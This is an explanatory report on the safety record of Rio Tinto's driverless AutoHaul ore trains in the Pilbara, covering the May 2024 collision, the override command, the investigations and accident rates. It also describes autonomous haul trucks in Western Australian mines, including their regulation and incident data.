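Rio Tinto suspended the on-site override while the investigation continued, Trains reported, citing the Australian Financial Review. A spokesman said that after reviews since the collision, the company was confident that its signalling system, operating procedures and AutoHaul were safe. The company promised to cooperate with ONRSR and implement any recommendations. It also rejected the union's claims, according to Mining Monthly's *Latest Pilbara train crash caused by "catastrophic failure"*.

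The union called the suspension "a tacit confirmation" of its explanation. That goes too far, because a careful operator would suspend any procedure that might have contributed to the collision. Still, the company evidently thought the override relevant enough to stop using it. Its assurance that the railway was safe may have been true once the override was suspended, but that is little evidence of how safe the railway was on the night of the collision.

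Rio Tinto kept using AutoHaul after the collision. According to the union, it used the system to drive the recovered train back to Cape Lambert immediately afterward, which made the crew very uneasy.

### The protections that failed

If the union is right about the override, one command to the wrong train got past several protections.

| Protection | What it should have done | What apparently happened |
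|---|---|---|
| Train protection | Keep the second train out of the occupied section | The override set it aside |
| Restriction to attended trains | Keep the command from taking effect on a driverless train | Nothing enforced it effectively |
| Supervisor's check | Catch the wrong choice of train | The supervisor missed the error, or the check did not take place |
| 30-second response | Brake the train if no driver answered | It did not prevent the collision |
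| Lookout | See the wagons and brake | Nobody was on board |
| Stop command from Perth | Stop the train once someone saw the danger | It came too late, failed or was never sent |

The 30-second response is the hardest to explain. The train had no driver to acknowledge the prompt, so it should have braked when the time ran out. At 75 km/h it would have travelled 625 m by then and needed at least about 700 m more to stop, so it may already have been too close. Alternatively, the timer may not have run in autonomous mode, or the onboard computer may have acknowledged the prompt in the driver's place. Either of those two faults would be a serious design flaw, because the prompt would then have protected only trains with a driver.

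By the union's times, the mayday came about 13 minutes before the impact. A train would cover 16 km in that time at 75 km/h, or 6.5 km at 30 km/h. Even with the weak braking assumed earlier for a 1% descent, a train takes less than seven minutes to stop from 75 km/h. If the person who broadcast the mayday knew which train was the threat, there should have been time to stop it.

Rio Tinto can stop a train remotely, as the level crossing scanners do by shortening its movement authority. None of the public accounts explains why this train was not stopped that way. Perhaps the controllers did not yet know which train was in danger of colliding, or the override also blocked a later stop command. The union's times are approximate, but they would have to be wrong by at least six minutes to account for it.

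The supervisor's check was a weak defence because it depended on a person noticing the same detail that the controller had got wrong. If 1% of round trips end in a recovery, there would be about 118 recoveries a year. At the error rates assumed earlier, a supervisor who works out the right train independently would let a wrong command through about once every 85 years, while one who approves by habit would do so about once every nine years.

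Software could check whether the selected train has a driver on board and refuse the command if not. If that check failed once in 1,000 times, the nine years would become more than 9,000. This would also fit the operator's legal duty to eliminate a risk where reasonably practicable.

The union argues that a driver would have realised the mistake and stopped the train. That is likely, since a driver approaching from the south would have had no reason to expect an order to join a recovery. But answering a prompt does not prove that a driver is paying attention. On 2 March 2024, a BHP driver at Port Hedland set a train moving towards another standing 325 m ahead. According to the ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision*, the driver acknowledged four alerts without being aware of it, and each response held off the automatic brakes. The driver,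 who was on a fourth consecutive night shift, woke when the trains collided.

### Human error, automation failure or change management

If the union is right, a controller chose the wrong train and a supervisor failed to notice, but these errors were only the first step. People will occasionally choose the wrong item from a list, especially during a breakdown at midnight, and engineers should design safety-critical commands to allow for this. Retraining or disciplining the two people would leave the next controller able to make the same mistake.

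"Automation failure" is accurate if it means the whole system, including the commands that people can send. It is a less accurate description of the driving software, which may have worked as designed by driving as far as its authority allowed. Rio Tinto may have meant this when it defended AutoHaul. But whichever computer is responsible, a system has a design fault if it lets a driverless train accept an order that only a driver can carry out safely.

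Poor change management best fits the public evidence as an explanation. Change management is how an operator checks the effects of a change before introducing it. Rio Tinto had recently introduced the override to fix a problem revealed by an earlier collision. The override relied on a driver, but most trains on the railway had none. Before introducing it, Rio Tinto should have examined what would happen if the command reached the wrong train. That would have shown the need for a technical block, or at least for a test of how a driverless train responded to the command.

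ONRSR is investigating whether "project change management practices" affected the safety of the autonomous system. If the records showed that controllers never sent the override to the second train, or that the train misinterpreted a correct command, an equipment fault would be a better explanation than a failure in those practices.

Investigators have found the same weakness behind other Australian rail accidents. At Wallan in Victoria, a fire put signals out of action in February 2020, and the track manager, the Australian Rail Track Corporation, improvised a new way of working. It then changed the method more than once, turning off all the signals, no longer requiring drivers to repeat instructions back to controllers, and finally sending trains through a side loop. The driver of a passenger train did not know about the change and entered the loop at more than 100 km/h. The train derailed,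 and two rail workers died. ONRSR found that nobody had done a formal, structured risk assessment before the improvised working began.

Like the override, the arrangements at Wallan were for a degraded mode, a way of working when normal operation has failed. The track manager later agreed to assess the risks of any working method that departed from its established rules and to have its executives approve the method before use.

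Weak change management was also among the causes of the 2018 runaway on BHP's railway, according to the ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022), which lists poor risk assessment and unclear communication to drivers about a safety-critical action as other causes.

Rio Tinto had a closer warning from a 2019 collision on its own railway at Weipa in Queensland. The driver could not slow the train because nobody had opened the valve connecting the locomotive's brake pipe to the wagons, or done the test that would have revealed this, according to the ATSB's *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision*. The operator had not applied its process for managing changes when it automated a train unloading station or when the equipment that monitored the rear of the train stopped working. The ATSB concluded that the operator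 had therefore missed opportunities to review whether its procedures were still adequate.

Rio Tinto does not appear to have said whether it assessed the risks of the override, or whether it applied to ONRSR for a variation or only notified ONRSR of the change. If it neither applied for a variation nor notified ONRSR, the regulator may not have known about the override until the collision.

### The investigations

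No outcome of ONRSR's investigation appears to be public as of December 2026. The regulator said in mid-2024 that it had reviewed Rio Tinto's immediate response and carried out inspections to check that the company had taken appropriate corrective action. It did not say what the action was.

The regulatory section of ONRSR's next annual report does not mention the collision. ONRSR had 33 investigations open at the end of June 2025 but named only a few, and the three in which it had laid charges that year concerned other accidents. Its list of prosecutions, as of July 2026, does not include the collision either, but the list covers only finished cases and would not show a pending charge. ONRSR's *Media Statements 2026* (2026), which runs to August, also does not mention the collision.

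An improvement notice, which orders an operator to correct a safety problem, would be easier to miss because ONRSR's annual reports describe only some of them. ONRSR issued 19 in 2023–24 and seven in 2024–25. No notice to Rio Tinto about the collision appears to be public.

The silence does not mean that ONRSR has cleared the company. The three cases in which it laid charges in 2024–25 arose from accidents between July 2022 and January 2023, so charges can come more than two years after an accident. An investigation can also end without a conviction. In December 2019 a freight train ran into the back of a grain train at Jumperkine in Western Australia and killed a rail worker. ONRSR charged the operator, Pacific National, but dropped the case after accepting, in May 2023, a legally binding promise of safety improvements.

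Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported in July 2024 that the ATSB had decided not to investigate the Pilbara collision. The headline is misleading, because that decision did not clear Rio Tinto of fault. The bureau's reason does not appear to be public. The bureau is very unlikely to have considered the accident too minor, since it did investigate BHP's collision at Port Hedland, in which a train moving at no more than 12 km/h injured nobody and damaged no rolling stock.

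The decision makes it harder for other railways to learn from the collision. The ATSB would normally have published a full report on the causes, including what controllers sent and how the train responded. ONRSR investigates partly to decide whether anyone broke the law, and does not routinely publish its full investigation reports. It did publish case studies of Wallan and of a fatal level crossing collision at Bindarrah in South Australia, with extracts from its investigation reports, and could do the same for this collision.

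## The accident record since 2018

Driverless AutoHaul trains have had four publicly known accidents since the service began in July 2018: three derailments and the collision of May 2024. No injuries have been reported in any of them, and neither Rio Tinto nor a government body appears to have published a cause.

### The four known accidents

| Date | Place | Damage | Injuries | Official cause | Who investigated |
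|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2022 | Gudai-Darri line | 20 loaded wagons | None reported | Unpublished | ONRSR; the ATSB declined |
| 17 June 2023 | About 20 km from Dampier | About 30 wagons | None reported | Unpublished | Rio Tinto; ONRSR commented on the safety systems |
| 11 February 2024 | About 120 km from Dampier | About 38 empty wagons | None reported | Unpublished | Rio Tinto, which notified regulators |
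| 13 May 2024 | About 80 km from Karratha | 22 wagons and three locomotives | None reported | Unpublished | ONRSR and Rio Tinto; the ATSB declined |

Reports of the 2022 derailment differ on the number of wagons. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto gets its Gudai-Darri line back into operation after derailment* says 20 wagons at the rear ended up on their sides. Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* describes a train of 30 wagons, which is implausible because the railway's standard train has 240.

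The derailments delayed ore for days. *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed* reported that derailed wagons blocked one of two lines to the ports in June 2023. The line reopened four days later with speed restrictions, according to a headline on Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau* page. Shaw (2024) wrote in *Rio Tinto's autonomous train derails in Western Australia* that operations resumed after a week and that Rio Tinto shipped ore from port stockpiles in the meantime. The February 2024 derailment was also on a double-track section, so trains in both directions took turns on the remaining track.

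The table leaves out two accidents. Ten loaded wagons derailed in February 2018, before ONRSR had approved driverless service. The collision at Marandoo, which the Mining and Energy Union mentions without a date, may not have involved a driverless train.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an AutoHaul accident after May 2024. A small derailment at a remote mine could easily go unnoticed, but the public would probably hear about one that blocked a main line for days.

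### What caused them

| Possible cause | Accidents publicly attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Track | None |
| Wagon | None |
| Driving software | None, though the union blames it for the breakdown that preceded the May 2024 collision |
| Procedure | May 2024, according to the union |
| No public explanation | September 2022, June 2023 and February 2024 |

Officials or the company commented on the safety equipment after each derailment. In 2022, ONRSR's early assessment was that the onboard automated safety systems had operated as required, according to Mining Review. It gave a similar initial view in June 2023, according to Trains' *Investigation begins after autonomous ore train derails in Australia* (2023). In February 2024, Rio Tinto managing director Richard Cohen said AutoHaul's systems had "worked as required", according to QMEB's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks*.

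These statements do not explain why the wagons derailed. Derailing wagons often break the connections between them, which makes the train brake automatically, so the equipment may have worked properly after the derailment had begun. Mining Review also says the ATSB declined to investigate in 2022 because the train's emergency brake had been applied, but that does not explain the derailment either.

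A wheel can climb off the rail when the sideways force on it is too large for the weight holding it down. Misaligned track can create that force, and so can the couplings on a curve, which pull wagons inwards when the train is stretched and push them outwards when it is bunched. The driving software affects the coupling forces through the throttle and brakes, so it could contribute to a derailment even if train protection worked perfectly. A broken wheel or a seized bearing could also derail a wagon.

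The train that derailed in February 2024 was unloaded, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous train derails in Western Australia*. An empty wagon weighs roughly a fifth as much as a loaded one, so a smaller sideways force can derail it. Track and coupling forces are therefore both plausible causes, but the wagons' low weight does not make one more likely than the other.

An earlier accident on the same railway shows that a driver may not be able to prevent a derailment. On 15 December 2015, before AutoHaul trains ran in regular traffic, an empty train derailed about 50 km north of Tom Price. The ATSB's *Derailment of Rio Tinto train ND575, near Tom Price, Western Australia* concluded that the track was probably slightly out of line and shifted further as the train passed over it. A driver would struggle to see a small misalignment from a moving cab and could not see it grow under the wagons behind.

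Investigators could tell these causes apart by measuring the track, examining broken parts and calculating the coupling forces from the train's throttle and brake records. Rio Tinto presumably did at least some of this, but does not appear to have published the results.

### Distance run and the accident rate

Rio Tinto does not appear to publish the distance its driverless trains cover each year. The company had reported a total of 4.5 million km by June 2019, and its announcements implied a pace of 640,000 km a month for the first half of that year. If the trains kept that pace, they would cover 7.7 million km a year and reach a total of about 62 million km by the end of November 2026.

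The estimate assumes that traffic and the driverless share have stayed the same since 2019. It puts the total at 11 million km in about April 2020, which fits Yusuf and colleagues' figure from that year. The monthly pace is also plausible given the earlier estimate of 11,800 round trips a year, which assumed that each train carries 28,000 tonnes of ore. ICT Career's *Driverless train derails* says each wagon carries up to 118 tonnes, which gives a similar load of about 28,300 tonnes for 240 wagons.

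Trip length is less certain. Rio Tinto gave an average round trip of about 800 km, but the ATSB described a cluster of mines about 250 km from Dampier, which would make the round trip about 500 km. The low estimate below uses 500 km and keeps the driverless share at 81%. The high estimate uses 800 km and assumes that every ore train has run without a crew since June 2019.

| Estimate | Distance per year | Total to November 2026 | Accidents per million km | 95% range |
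|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low distance | 4.8 million km | 40 million km | 0.10 | 0.03–0.26 |
| Central | 7.7 million km | 62 million km | 0.06 | 0.02–0.17 |
| High distance | 9.4 million km | 75 million km | 0.05 | 0.01–0.14 |

The central estimate is one known accident every 15 million km, or about one every two years. The ranges are wide because they are based on only four known accidents. A railway that averaged anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2 accidents over the same distance could plausibly have had four.

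The ranges allow for chance but not for accidents that never became public. Ten such accidents would raise the central rate from 0.06 to 0.23 per million km. The table's figures are therefore best read as a minimum rate for accidents of all sizes, or as a rough estimate of the rate for accidents large enough to make the news.

All four accidents also happened close together, within about 20 months, during which the trains covered roughly a fifth of the total distance. If accidents occurred at random and at a constant rate, four would be that close together only about 3% of the time. Something may have changed on the railway in those months, such as the condition of the track or the wagons. But the pattern could still be a coincidence, since unusual patterns are easy to find when looking back at a short list.

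### Accidents on trains with drivers

Trains with drivers also run into stationary trains, as the driverless AutoHaul train did in May 2024. On 2 March that year, a BHP driver's train hit a stationary one at Finucane Island, near Port Hedland. The driver had more than 30 years' experience, but had recently had surgery for two suspected spider bites and was sleeping with the lights on for fear of another. The driver rated the quality of that sleep at 1 out of 10, according to the ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B, at Finucane Island Balloon Loop* (2024).

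The locomotive had a vigilance system to detect an inattentive driver. If the driver did nothing for 70 seconds, warning lights came on. A tone followed five seconds later, and the emergency brake 15 seconds after that. The driver reset the system four times without being aware of doing so. BHP has since proposed making the interval random and requiring different responses, so that drivers cannot reset the system out of habit.

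AutoHaul eliminates the risk of driver fatigue on the main line because a computer drives the trains. But the Finucane Island collision happened in a port yard with no signals, where drivers had to keep their distance by eye. In 2019 Rio Tinto still used drivers in its own ports and coastal yards, so driverless operation on the main line could not prevent this kind of accident there.

On 22 September 2019, a Rio Tinto subsidiary's empty ore train hit stationary wagons near a loading station at Weipa in Queensland. The driver was awake but could not slow the train because a closed valve had cut off the wagons' brakes. The cab broke away from the locomotive and trapped the driver, who had minor injuries, according to the ATSB. With nobody on board, there would have been no injury, but the train would still have crashed unless equipment had tested the brakes before departure.

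BHP's runaway train on 5 November 2018 did more damage than the four known AutoHaul accidents combined. The driver was outside the cab when the 42,500-tonne train rolled away, and the derailment destroyed 245 ore wagons, two locomotives and 2 km of track. The AutoHaul accidents affected about 110 wagons in total.

The ATSB found that other drivers had also left the cab without setting the air brakes, and that BHP relied on drivers to remember this step and had few checks that they had done it. BHP now requires drivers to go through the steps with train control before leaving the cab. Automation would have removed the risk of a driver forgetting the step, but its designers could have not realised the step was needed, because BHP had not properly examined how its new electronic brakes interacted with its other systems.

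Other crewed freight trains continue to have serious accidents. Shaw reports that a derailment outside Port Hedland on 30 December 2023 was still holding back shipments by Fortescue, another iron ore company, six weeks later. *Interim report reveals runaway coal train reached 90km/h in Hunter Valley* (Smith, 2026) describes a runaway in New South Wales involving three locomotives and 96 wagons.

These accidents show that collisions, derailments and runaways can still happen with a driver. Showing that they are more common with a driver would require counting accidents over a known distance, and these are only individual cases.

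### Deaths in the cab

Train crews are often at the point of impact in a collision. At about 2 am on 24 December 2019, a Pacific National freight train ran into the back of a stationary grain train near Jumperkine in Western Australia. Grain poured into the damaged cab, and the driver died.

ONRSR charged Pacific National with failing to manage fatigue, alleging among other things that it did not provide a second worker on early-morning trains or plan breaks for drivers. Pacific National's *Enforceable Voluntary Undertaking*, which ended the prosecution without an admission of liability, commits the company to measures costing about A$3.3 million, including legal costs. One measure is a trial of equipment that detects signals and obstructions to help keep drivers alert. The company had already begun putting two people in the cab between midnight and 6 am on some routes.

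A second person in the cab may notice that the driver is falling asleep, but is also at risk in a crash. On 31 December 2023, a Pacific National train hit a truck at Bindarrah, South Australia, killing the two train drivers in the cab. The truck driver was unhurt.

The level crossing had working lights and bells but no barriers. According to ONRSR, the truck was travelling at 97 km/h, and its driver noticed the lights and the approaching train only about 150 m from the crossing. He accelerated to try to get across first. At 97 km/h the truck would have covered that distance in under six seconds. Braking at the 0.31 m/s² assumed earlier for an ore train would have slowed the freight train by only about 6 km/h in that time. The truck driver had also heard the train's horn, but this warning was not enough.

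A driverless train would probably have hit the truck too, even with laser scanners at the crossing, but the two drivers would not have died. The ATSB's *Review of level crossing collisions involving trains and heavy road vehicles* found that collisions with heavy vehicles were more likely to injure people on the train and to derail it. For the safety of train crews, this is the strongest argument for driverless trains.

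Two other accidents killed railway workers on trains. Two workers died in the derailment at Wallan in 2020, and a driver died at Westwood, Queensland, in June 2021 after a train passed a stop signal and hit another train. Including those at Jumperkine and Bindarrah, there were at least six deaths between July 2018 and June 2024.

If trains across the country covered 227.5 million km in each of those six years, as they did in 2017–18, there was about one such death per 228 million train-km. At that rate, AutoHaul's trains, which cover an estimated 7.7 million km a year, would have about one every 30 years if they carried drivers. This estimate is rough because the national distance includes passenger trains, and the risks on Pilbara ore trains may be different. It suggests that removing drivers from the main line has a small safety benefit for crews.

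### The claim that nobody has been hurt

In its coverage of the May 2024 collision, MQWorld wrote that none of Rio Tinto's recent driverless derailments had injured anyone. The public accounts of all four accidents support this.

They do not support the broader claim that nobody has been hurt in AutoHaul's operations since 2018. Rio Tinto does not appear to report injuries among its response teams separately, or to say whether its trains have hit anyone on the line.

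The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Nationally, at least four accidents in six years killed someone on board a train. At that rate, a railway with a driver on every train would have about an 83% chance of running 62 million km without such an accident. In three of the four AutoHaul accidents, a driver might well have been unhurt because only wagons derailed. In the 2022 accident, those wagons were at the rear of the train, far behind the locomotives.

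The May 2024 collision was different because it badly damaged three locomotives. A driver on the moving train might have stopped it in time, but a driver who did not could have been killed, as happened at Jumperkine.

### The claim that automation caused no accident

MQWorld also said that none of the derailments had been linked to automation. It published this soon after the May 2024 collision, before ONRSR could have completed its investigation. Within days, the Mining and Energy Union linked the collision to automation.

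The initial statements from ONRSR and Rio Tinto support the claim if it means that train protection did not fail in the three derailments. If it means that the driving software did not contribute, there is no public evidence either way, because nobody has released the throttle and brake records or an analysis of the coupling forces.

For the May 2024 collision, the claim also depends on whether "automation" means only the driving software or includes the commands controllers can send. If the union is right about the override, the claim can be true only if "automation" means just the driving software.

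The evidence therefore does not rule out automation as a cause of accidents, but it also does not show that automation caused any of the three derailments. Those could have resulted from track or wagon faults that would also have derailed a crewed train.

### The claim that driverless trains are safer

AutoHaul has had three known derailments in 62 million km, or 0.05 per million km, about a tenth of the national freight rate in 2017–18. But the national count includes derailments too small to make the news. At the national rate, AutoHaul would have had about 31 derailments, so 28 would have to be missing from the public record for the rates to match.

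That many unreported derailments seems unlikely, so Rio Tinto's railway may well be safer than the average freight line. The difference could have nothing to do with removing the drivers, because Rio Tinto's trains are similar to one another and run on a line built for heavy loads, and the company controls the maintenance of the track and wagons. Its crewed trains may also have had a low derailment rate.

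The collision rate is even harder to interpret because it is based on one collision. The estimate is 0.016 per million km, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.09, which includes the national collision rate. If the Marandoo collision also involved a driverless train, the estimate would double.

The best comparison would be with Rio Tinto's own trains before automation, or with BHP's and Fortescue's trains in the same region. Even complete records might not quickly show whether driverless trains are safer. Suppose crewed trains had six major derailments and driverless trains had three over the same distance. If the two were equally safe, driverless trains would still have three or fewer of the nine derailments about one time in four by chance.

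Rio Tinto's driverless trains are also hard to compare with its earlier trains because the company fitted electronically controlled brakes and new train protection as part of the same project, and both could make a crewed train safer. A fall in accidents after 2018 would show that the whole project had helped, but not how much of the improvement came from removing drivers.

### Gaps in public reporting

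Railway operators must report derailments, collisions and other serious events to ONRSR, but the public sees little detail about most of them and may not learn what caused a serious accident. ONRSR's *2024-25 Annual Report* counts 881 occurrences in Category A, the more serious class. The regulator began only 24 formal investigations that year, and the report describes just a few by name.

ONRSR's national *Rail Safety Report* (2025) is now interactive, and the regulator's quarterly figures go back to July 2022. But ONRSR does not appear to publish separate figures for driverless and crewed freight trains, so no one can calculate an official accident rate for AutoHaul.

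To calculate one, outsiders would need:

- the distance run each year, with and without someone on board
- every derailment and collision, including minor ones, and the cause of each
- every broken coupling, and every time train protection or a controller had to stop a train to prevent an accident
- injuries among response teams, track workers and the public

Rio Tinto should already have most of this information, and must report the more serious events to ONRSR. Records of near misses and broken couplings would be especially useful because these events happen more often than major accidents. If the union is right that trains regularly break apart at the crest where the May 2024 breakdown began, a year of records might be enough to show whether the driving software handles that hill better or worse than drivers did.

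## Driverless trucks inside mines and on private haul roads

Off-road haul trucks, which often carry more than 200 tonnes, bring ore out of the pit before Pilbara trains take it to port. Mining companies first used driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008, in Chile and Australia, ten years before AutoHaul entered service. The trucks share their roads with crewed bulldozers, graders and water carts, so keeping vehicles apart is harder in a mine than on a railway.

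### How an autonomous haulage system works

An autonomous haulage system consists of the vehicles, maps, radio network and control software that run driverless trucks. The mine sets aside an area for the trucks and controls who can enter it. A crewed vehicle must usually carry equipment that broadcasts its position and shows its driver where the trucks are heading, or travel with an escort vehicle that has this equipment, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US government's occupational safety research institute.

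Inside the area, the system works like this:

1. Staff survey the roads, loading points and dumps, and enter them on a digital map.
2. The control software assigns each truck a route to an excavator and then to a dump or crusher.
3. The truck finds its position by satellite and steers along its lane on the map.
4. The software reserves the next stretch of lane for that truck. Crewed vehicles nearby see this "permission line" on their screens.
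5. Sensors on the truck, such as laser scanners, look for obstacles, and the truck brakes if they find one.
6. If the truck loses radio contact, it stops.

Like a train's movement authority, the permission line reserves space ahead of a vehicle and depends on radio. The table shows how the two differ.

| | AutoHaul train | Mine truck |
|---|---|---|
| What it follows | Rails | A lane on a map that staff change as the pit grows |
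| How the system finds other vehicles | Circuits in the track detect trains | Vehicles report their own positions |
| Detecting obstacles | Scanners at level crossings | Sensors on the truck |
| After losing radio contact | Can run to the end of its authority | Stops at once |

The second difference matters most for safety. A broken-down train still occupies its track section whether or not its radio works, but a crewed vehicle in a mine disappears from the control software if its transmitter fails or someone switches it off. Only the driverless truck's own sensors can then prevent a collision.

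Those sensors are more useful on a truck than they would be on a train, because a truck can stop much sooner. A truck travelling at 40 km/h on level ground stops in about 31 m, assuming it slows at 2 m/s². A loaded ore train travelling at 75 km/h needs at least 700 m.

Stopping is not always safe for a truck. Unlike a train on rails, a truck that brakes hard on a wet road may slide into the next lane.

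### What a mine must do before the trucks run

Rio Tinto needed the rail regulator's approval to take drivers off its trains. For driverless trucks, Western Australia's mine-safety law requires the mine operator to have a safety management system in place before mining begins. The operator must also notify WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, before introducing the trucks.

WorkSafe WA's *HRA 1*, part of its list of high-risk mining activities, includes introducing or substantially changing "externally-controlled" mobile plant, a term that presumably covers driverless trucks. The operator must notify the regulator of a listed activity, wait for the regulator to acknowledge the notice and for a waiting period to pass, and then carry out the activity as the notice describes, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Notification of high risk mining activity*. The waiting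 period varies by activity and is 30 days for installing high-voltage equipment. WorkSafe WA's *MON 2* requires a separate notice 45 days before starting a new mine or additional operations at an existing one.

Acknowledging a notice is a weaker check than rail accreditation. The notice gives WorkSafe time to ask questions, but the published rules do not require WorkSafe to decide whether the operator has shown it can manage the risks.

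The earlier law came closer to requiring approval, since operators had to submit a project management plan covering the trucks' navigation, layers of protection, maintenance, training and emergency response. Adding driverless trucks to an existing mine counted as a substantial change and required an addendum to the plan. New work health and safety laws replaced this system on 31 March 2022, according to a notice on the old website of the Department of Mines and Petroleum.

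The main guidance, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), predates that change. A working group of mine operators, manufacturers and officials wrote this code of practice. A government directory for businesses still lists it under the current law (ABLIS, *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*). An operator may use another method if it is at least as safe, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable.

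Unlike rail law, the code sets a benchmark for driverless operation, which should be at least as safe as a conventional mine would reasonably be, even when the trucks lose communications. Under the code, operators should keep driverless and crewed vehicles apart where possible, design systems that fail to a safe state, and control changes to software, maps and roads. The code does not cover railways or remote operations centres, even though a controller's mistake in Perth can endanger someone in the pit.

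The code's working group also exchanged drafts and ideas with the committee preparing ISO 17757, the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. The standard, first published in 2017, covers the whole system, including positioning, obstacle detection, communications and access to the area. An operator that follows it must still meet its legal duty.

WorkSafe WA's code *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, updated in August 2026, covers the design and maintenance of mine roads, which also affect safety. In New South Wales, where mines had adopted driverless trucks much more slowly, the NSW Resources Regulator urges companies in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* (2022) to contact it while they are still studying whether a project is feasible.

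### How many trucks there are

There were 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022, according to a count cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick. Australia had 706, about two-thirds of the total. The worldwide total had grown by 39% in a year, and the same source forecast that it would pass 1,800 by the end of 2025, which implies slower growth of about 19% a year. If the total grew by 19% to 39% a year from 2022, there would be roughly 2,100 to 4,000 trucks in 2026.

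Australia's share has probably fallen since 2022 because China has been adding large fleets. In May 2025 the state-owned power company Huaneng put 100 battery-electric driverless trucks into service at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Mines in Chile and in Canada's oil sands also use driverless trucks. The technology is starting to reach smaller sites such as quarries. *Epiroc to deploy LinkOA for driverless haulage at Australian quarry* (Cassels, 2026) reports an order from the building materials company Heidelberg Materials.

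In the Pilbara, Rio Tinto had fitted about 20% of its nearly 400 trucks for driverless operation by 2017. By the time of Haight and Burgess-Limerick's study, about 82% of its Western Australian iron ore fleet was driverless. The company had a strong commercial reason to automate because, according to the OECD, each driverless truck worked about 1,000 hours more than a conventional one in 2016, and loading and hauling cost 15% less per unit.

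Roy Hill, an iron ore mine owned by Hancock Iron Ore, instead converted trucks it already had, from more than one manufacturer, to run on one control system from the Swedish equipment company Epiroc. KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world’s largest single autonomous mine* reported in 2023 that the mine planned to convert 96 trucks, with work running until 2024. The finished fleet has 78 trucks, which controllers supervise from Perth, 1,100 km away.

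By November 2026 those trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Thirteen months earlier, Epiroc (2025) had put the total at more than 250 million tonnes since the system began running in July 2021.

That sudden doubling is plausible. The company had earlier reported moving 200 million tonnes in 846,000 trips, or about 236 tonnes a trip. At that load, 78 trucks would each need to make about 34 trips a day to move another 250 million tonnes in 13 months. That allows 42 minutes per trip, and the average round trip was only about 6 km. The first 250 million tonnes took much longer because Roy Hill was still converting trucks.

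Shahid (2026), in *Roy Hill enters second decade of running Pilbara ore mine from Perth*, reports that the mine has shipped more than 500 million tonnes of ore since 2015. This figure is similar to the trucks' total, but it counts only ore sent to customers, including some from before the trucks were driverless, while the trucks' total also includes waste rock.

### What the official incident count includes

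Western Australia's regulator published summaries of mining incidents reported between January 2010 and May 2021. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 that involved driverless haul trucks.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Conflict with a crewed vehicle | 18, including 7 collisions |
| Loss of traction on a wet road | 10 |
| Mechanical or electrical fault | 10 |
| Other | 15 |

Some of the others had little to do with automation. Three happened while a person was driving the truck, and another happened when lightning struck a truck and made a tyre explode.

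These numbers are not enough to determine whether driverless trucks are safer, because the database does not give the hours the trucks worked and the fleet grew greatly over the period. Near misses are probably undercounted. Under the 2015 code, an operator had to report a truck that moved without a command or failed to stop, but a near miss with an oncoming vehicle was only "potentially reportable".

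The count also includes incidents that differ widely in seriousness. In the 2014 collision described below, a water cart driver had minor injuries. Most of the other incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe caused damage or were near misses, and they discuss death only as a plausible outcome.

### Comparisons with crewed trucks

The benefit to truck drivers is the easiest to establish, because someone who is not in the cab cannot fall while climbing down from it, suffer years of vibration or be hurt when the truck rolls over. In May 2018 a driverless truck slid on a mine ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. The accident damaged the truck and could have seriously injured a driver had one been aboard.

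It is harder to tell whether the trucks have fewer collisions, and the available comparisons measure incidents and near misses, not injuries.

| Source | What it counts | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues | Safety-related incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Rio Tinto | Collision near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 |
| BHP | Collision incidents | – | 75% fewer |

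*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), the source of the figures in the first row, examines 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine. The rate for driverless trucks was only about 11% lower than for crewed trucks. Pascoe and colleagues concluded that automation had changed the mine's risks without eliminating them. The most common hazard was inattention with crewed trucks and road conditions with driverless ones.

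Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a much more favourable figure from work by Pascoe's team on BHP's Jimblebar mine, which appears to be the same research. The overall rate of truck incidents there fell from 590 to 51 per million hours between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* repeats this as a fall of more than 90%.

Both results could be right. A simple average of yearly rates gives the first year, when a few driverless trucks were still having early problems, as much weight as a later year with a full fleet. That would make the driverless average look high even if the trucks had become much safer. The two calculations may also have used different kinds of hours.

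The fall at Jimblebar may not be due to automation alone. The mine was new, so its roads, procedures and staff experience were probably improving at the same time. A fair test would compare Jimblebar with a similar mine that kept its drivers over the same years.

Rio Tinto's figures show a tenfold difference, but most of its driverless sites are in Australia, while many of its crewed ones are elsewhere. The low rate may also depend on very few events. If 330 driverless trucks each worked 6,000 hours a year, a rate of 0.27 near misses per million hours would mean about one every two years, and a couple more would change the rate considerably.

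BHP compared Jimblebar with its mines where trucks still had drivers. It also said that events that could have killed someone fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore business between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, and partly credited automation. Both the comparison and the 65% figure come from the company itself, and the fall also reflects other safety measures, such as anti-collision equipment on crewed vehicles.

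Driverless trucks probably reduce collisions at well-run mines, but the evidence is too weak to estimate by how much, or to show that people who still work near the trucks suffer fewer injuries.

### Collisions with crewed vehicles

The August 2014 collision with a water cart at Jimblebar shows why the digital map has to match the markings on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a controller on a night shift directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop around to an excavator. The intersection and the loop were on the digital map, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers about it.

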